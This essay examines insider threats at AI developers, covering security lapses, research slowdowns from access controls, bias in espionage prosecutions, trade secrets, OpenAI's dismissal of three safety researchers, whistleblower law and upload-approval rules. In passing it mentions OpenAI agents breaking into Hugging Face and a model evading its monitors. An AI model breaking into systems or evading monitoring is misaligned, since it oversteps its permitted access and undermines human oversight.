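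Now suppose that a company has a lapse. Of the 160 companies with lapses, 90 don't take the threat seriously, so the probability that this company is one of them is 90 ÷ 160, or about 56 percent. Before we learned of the lapse, the probability was 50 percent. The lapse is therefore very weak evidence for the sceptic's view.

A sceptic could reasonably argue that fewer than 70 of the 100 serious companies would have lapses. If only 20 did, the probability would rise to 90 ÷ 110, or about 82 percent. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how often careful organisations have lapses.

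There is some reason to think insider controls fail often. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge number of secret documents from the US National Security Agency, although the agency clearly knew that foreign spies existed. A large organisation has thousands of people with access, and one overlooked setting or misjudged interview can be enough to let one of them take secrets. An executive who is sincerely worried about theft can also fail to get security staff and researchers to act.

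Several lapses would be stronger evidence than one only if they were separate failures. With the original figures, three independent lapses would raise the probability from 50 percent to about 68 percent. If one badly configured program let three engineers upload files, the company made only one mistake, and the probability should rise by much less.

The table is a particularly poor test of the best-known warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has spoken publicly about industrial espionage, but none of the six cases concerns Anthropic. The company may have better controls, may have been lucky, or may not have detected or disclosed a theft. Most of the warnings in developers' safety frameworks are about model weights, while the cases in the table involve chip documents, code and conversations, which a company could protect poorly even if it sincerely feared the theft of its weights.

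What a company does after it learns of a weakness is better evidence of whether it takes the threat seriously. Suppose 60 percent of companies that don't take it seriously would leave a known weakness unfixed for a year, compared with 15 percent of those that do. With the same even starting point, there would be an 80 percent chance that a company that left one unfixed doesn't take the threat seriously. These percentages are invented too, but the gap between them is plausible because a company can suffer a theft despite its best efforts, while leaving a known weakness unfixed is a choice.

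## What do stricter insider controls cost?

A company that leaves a known weakness unfixed may be careless, or it may have decided that the drawbacks of fixing it outweigh the benefits. Tighter controls slow down honest employees as well as thieves, and some employees may come under more suspicion than others. Some controls also make it harder to change jobs or to warn outsiders about the company.

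### Slower research

OpenAI's "information tenting" restricted employees to the projects they were cleared for. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of a Financial Times report, this made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one unnamed person said. Maginative reported that some staff found the rules almost impossible to work with.

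If access is all or nothing, an engineer who needs one result from another project has to be cleared for the whole project or go without the result. Without it, she may spend weeks repeating an experiment that a colleague has already run. But if the company clears everyone in her position, it restores much of the access it wanted to remove.

OpenAI seems to have reduced this friction over time. The same unnamed person said that more people were later "read in on the things they need to be" without learning about other projects, so some of the friction probably came from drawing the boundaries too crudely.

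None of these anonymous sources quantified the delay. The Decoder reported OpenAI's statement that the changes were part of a broader investment in security, but did not say whether they slowed anyone down.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that tenting takes up 3 percent of 1,000 researchers' time. The company loses the work of 30 people, or $30 million a year if each researcher costs $1 million a year. If losing a secret would cost the company $100 million, the value Dario Amodei put on some secrets, tenting pays for itself by preventing one such loss about every three years.

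The first restrictions usually slow work much less than the later ones. Google could have shut most of its staff out of its chip documents without slowing its chip work, but Ding would still have had access. To limit what he could take, Google would have had to give each engineer who used the documents access to only some of them, which would have slowed the work more.

OpenAI has accepted larger delays for security in general. In August 2026 it said it had paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, Axios reported. At the time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency". But the pauses were mainly a response to its models' capabilities, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI would give up to guard against its own staff.

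### Who comes under suspicion?

Ding is a Chinese national, and prosecutors charged him two years after the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, a programme that many scientists considered biased. The first Trump administration had launched it in 2018 to counter Chinese espionage and technology theft. Most of its prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin failed. In January 2022 the government dropped its charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and admitted it could no longer prove them, according to the law firm Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*.

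Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's national security division, ended the initiative the following month. In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said that genuine security concerns had driven the cases. But he thought that grouping them under one label had helped create a "harmful perception" that prosecutors applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China, or viewed people with family ties there differently. He added that the loss of trust could harm security by alienating communities that the Chinese government targets. He said the department would focus on the Chinese government and its agents, not on people of Chinese descent.

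Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, told a panel in June 2026 that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0" (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). He said investigations of researchers with links to China had risen sharply and most had not led to charges. Fisher defends people under investigation, so the cases he sees are not a representative sample. But investigations that end without charges leave little public record, and defence lawyers are among the few people who hear about them.

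Judge Chhabria had a similar worry about Ding's case. At the April 2025 hearing, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country (Eslinger, 2025, *Ex-Google Engineer Unlikely To Beat AI Trade Secrets Charges*). He still let the espionage charges go ahead.

Other cases give his suspicion mixed support. The Justice Department also prosecuted Anthony Levandowski over Google files, with no foreign government involved, so it might well have charged Ding with theft wherever he had planned to start his company. The suspicion is more plausible for the espionage counts, which Chhabria later threw out because the evidence of intent was too weak. But prosecutors have announced no espionage charges against the phone-chip engineers, even though some of the files in that case allegedly went to Iran. A proper test would require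 examining the cases that prosecutors considered but did not bring.

After the verdict, Ding's lawyers claimed that prosecutors had removed prospective jurors of Chinese descent because of their race. Each side in a US trial can reject a limited number of jurors without giving a reason, but not because of race. If one side plausibly accuses the other of doing so, the accused side must give its reason, and the judge decides whether that reason is genuine. Chhabria found the prosecutors' reasons credible and race-neutral, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026). His ruling covered only jury selection, so it did not resolve his earlier doubt about why prosecutors had brought the case.

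The government responds that it prosecutes people for what they do. "It is not a crime to want to help China succeed," prosecutor Casey Boome told the jury, as The Wire China reported. The crime, he said, was taking technology that belonged to someone else and building a business on it. This is a good answer to whether Ding was guilty of theft, but it does not address how prosecutors choose whom to investigate. They could choose unfairly and still catch people who are guilty.

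Employers face the same problem when they decide whom to watch. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers born in China and 4,000 born elsewhere, and that two per 1,000 in the first group steal, compared with one per 1,000 in the second. These numbers are invented, and the public cases don't establish any such difference. Even if the difference were real, a company that watched only its Chinese-born engineers would put 998 innocent people under suspicion and miss four of the six thieves.

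It would do better to watch for suspicious transfers, which a program can flag without knowing where anyone was born.

### What may an engineer take to the next job?

California law voids almost all agreements that stop people from working for a competitor after they leave a job. The main exceptions are for owners who sell a business. Google and OpenAI are both based in the state, so neither can protect its secrets there by forbidding engineers to join a rival.

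AI developers rely on confidentiality agreements and controls on files, which gives them a reason to define their secrets very broadly. If a company could claim everything an engineer had learned at work as a secret, a confidentiality agreement would amount to a ban on working for competitors.

The law tries to prevent this by leaving employees free to use their general skills, though not specific secrets they have memorised.

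Failed experiments are hard to classify. Suppose an engineer's new colleagues propose a method that she watched fail at her old company. She may reveal a trade secret if she tells them not to bother, but they will waste a month if she says nothing. It would be difficult to prove that her doubts came from that experiment, though, because any experienced engineer would doubt some methods.

Ding's lawyers presented him as an ordinary Silicon Valley employee preparing to start his own company while still working for a large one. In an FBI interview that the jury never heard, Ding said he thought "confidential" meant confidential from competitors, and that he took notes only for his career. When an agent asked whether Google might consider his Chinese start-up a competitor, he answered, "I didn't think like that."

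Prosecutors agreed that he was free to leave Google and start a company in China, but they objected to his taking documents. A ban on copying files restricts job mobility very little, because an engineer who obeys it can still leave with all her skills and start work elsewhere the next day.

Enforcing the ban can do much more harm. The restraining order kept Xuechen Li from joining OpenAI, and he lost his job offer. xAI had good evidence that he had copied files. But a court can issue such an order long before a trial, so a wrongly accused engineer could lose an offer before she could clear her name.

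The rulings in xAI's suit against OpenAI limit how much the fear of liability discourages companies from hiring from competitors. If Judge Lin had held that asking candidates about their past work was enough to make a company liable, employers would have had a strong reason to avoid such hiring altogether.

### When the leak is a warning

OpenAI removed three of its safety researchers at about the time its staff found the recorder in the conference room. The company said the researchers had violated its protocols for handling sensitive material, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (1 October 2026). No public evidence connects the removals to the recorder.

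The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, disputed OpenAI's account in a public letter to its safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator it had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

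On 9 October OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say exactly what the researchers had done.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule out of concern for safety. OpenAI may be unable to describe the breach without revealing the information it wanted to protect. The company has not published whether it has dismissed people who broke the same rule for other reasons, which would help in assessing the two accounts.

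OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He said his discussions with people outside the company were normal there. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed this, and argued that it would be much worse if OpenAI really did fire people for discussing non-confidential safety matters with outsiders.

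A single rule can prohibit both theft and safety warnings. Suppose a company forbids staff to send internal research outside without a manager's approval. One engineer wants to send a competitor the design of a training system. Another wants to send an outside evaluator records of a model evading its monitors, because she thinks her managers are ignoring the danger. The rule forbids both transfers, and data loss prevention software might flag them in the same way. To get approval, the second engineer would have to ask the managers she is complaining about.

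The company can reasonably reply that it cannot let each employee decide which secrets to share, because an engineer may misjudge what is sensitive and a thief can claim to be a whistleblower. US law partly solves this by protecting disclosures to particular recipients. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, people are immune from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law, although the immunity does not stop an employer from firing them.

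California's SB 53, which also requires developers to describe their security, restricts firing. It forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a danger, or to use contracts or policies to prevent the report. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

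The table applies this to an employee who shares confidential information about such a danger.

| Recipient | Would the company's rule allow it? | Does SB 53 protect the employee? |
|---|---|---|
| A manager with power to investigate | Yes | Yes |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Not as written | Yes, and the company cannot enforce the rule against her |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | Only with approval | Probably not |
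| A journalist | No | No |
| A competitor's safety team | Only with approval | No |

SB 53 therefore probably would not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR or Balesni's work with other companies, whatever they disclosed. It also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a safety researcher, but not a chip engineer who comes across a danger.

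Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and tell them each month what the company is doing about any report they make. US senators had earlier noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels, and asked whether the company followed the same practices itself (Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*).

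Legal protection does little for employees who don't know what they are allowed to do. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. This is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds to fire them, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong may avoid a wide range of harmless conversations. A company could reduce this effect by listing which outside evaluators staff may talk to, what they must remove from files before sharing them, and who can approve exceptions if their own manager refuses. It could still log every transfer, and permission to send files to an evaluator such as METR would be of little use to a thief.

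### Controls aimed at bulk copying

Ding took about 14,000 pages, but a researcher who wants to raise an alarm can often do so with a few. Controls that apply only to large transfers would therefore rarely affect whistleblowers or engineers doing ordinary work.

One such control requires a second person to approve large transfers. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the US National Security Agency announced a two-person rule for system administrators, and OpenAI now promises to require more than one person's approval for access to unreleased weights. A company could do the same for documents by holding any uploads to an outside account that exceed, say, 100 files a day until a second person approves them.

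Suppose one in every 1,000 employees reached that threshold on a given day. A company of 160,000 people would then have 160 requests to check. At five minutes each, that would be about 13 hours of work. A control that took every employee five minutes a day would use more than 13,000 hours daily.

The rule would have held up Ding's first upload of 129 files. But if he had known the threshold, he could have moved all 1,255 documents in 13 daily batches. If the rule had counted files over 30 days instead, he would have needed about a year, which is roughly how long he took. The rule is therefore much better at stopping impatient or careless thieves than patient ones.

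The second person who approves an upload also has to be independent of the employee making it. Ding's former intern swiped his badge for him while he was in China, and she might have approved his uploads too if Google had required approval and let him choose the approver. No AI developer has published results from a two-person rule, so the argument for one is based mostly on how the known thefts happened.

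CERT's cases provide slightly better evidence for reviewing employees' file transfers when they resign. A review of only the previous 60 days would have missed most of Ding's uploads, but a company could instead check every large transfer to an outside account as far back as its logs go.

If a full search takes one investigator a day, a company with 5,000 employees and 10 percent annual turnover would need 500 days of work a year, or a little over two full-time investigators. The company could review everyone who resigns, whatever their nationality or next employer, and let them leave on schedule unless it found something.

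A company can also use a resignation review to find out who has been talking to regulators. It could reduce that risk by searching only for large data transfers and reading messages only if it finds one.
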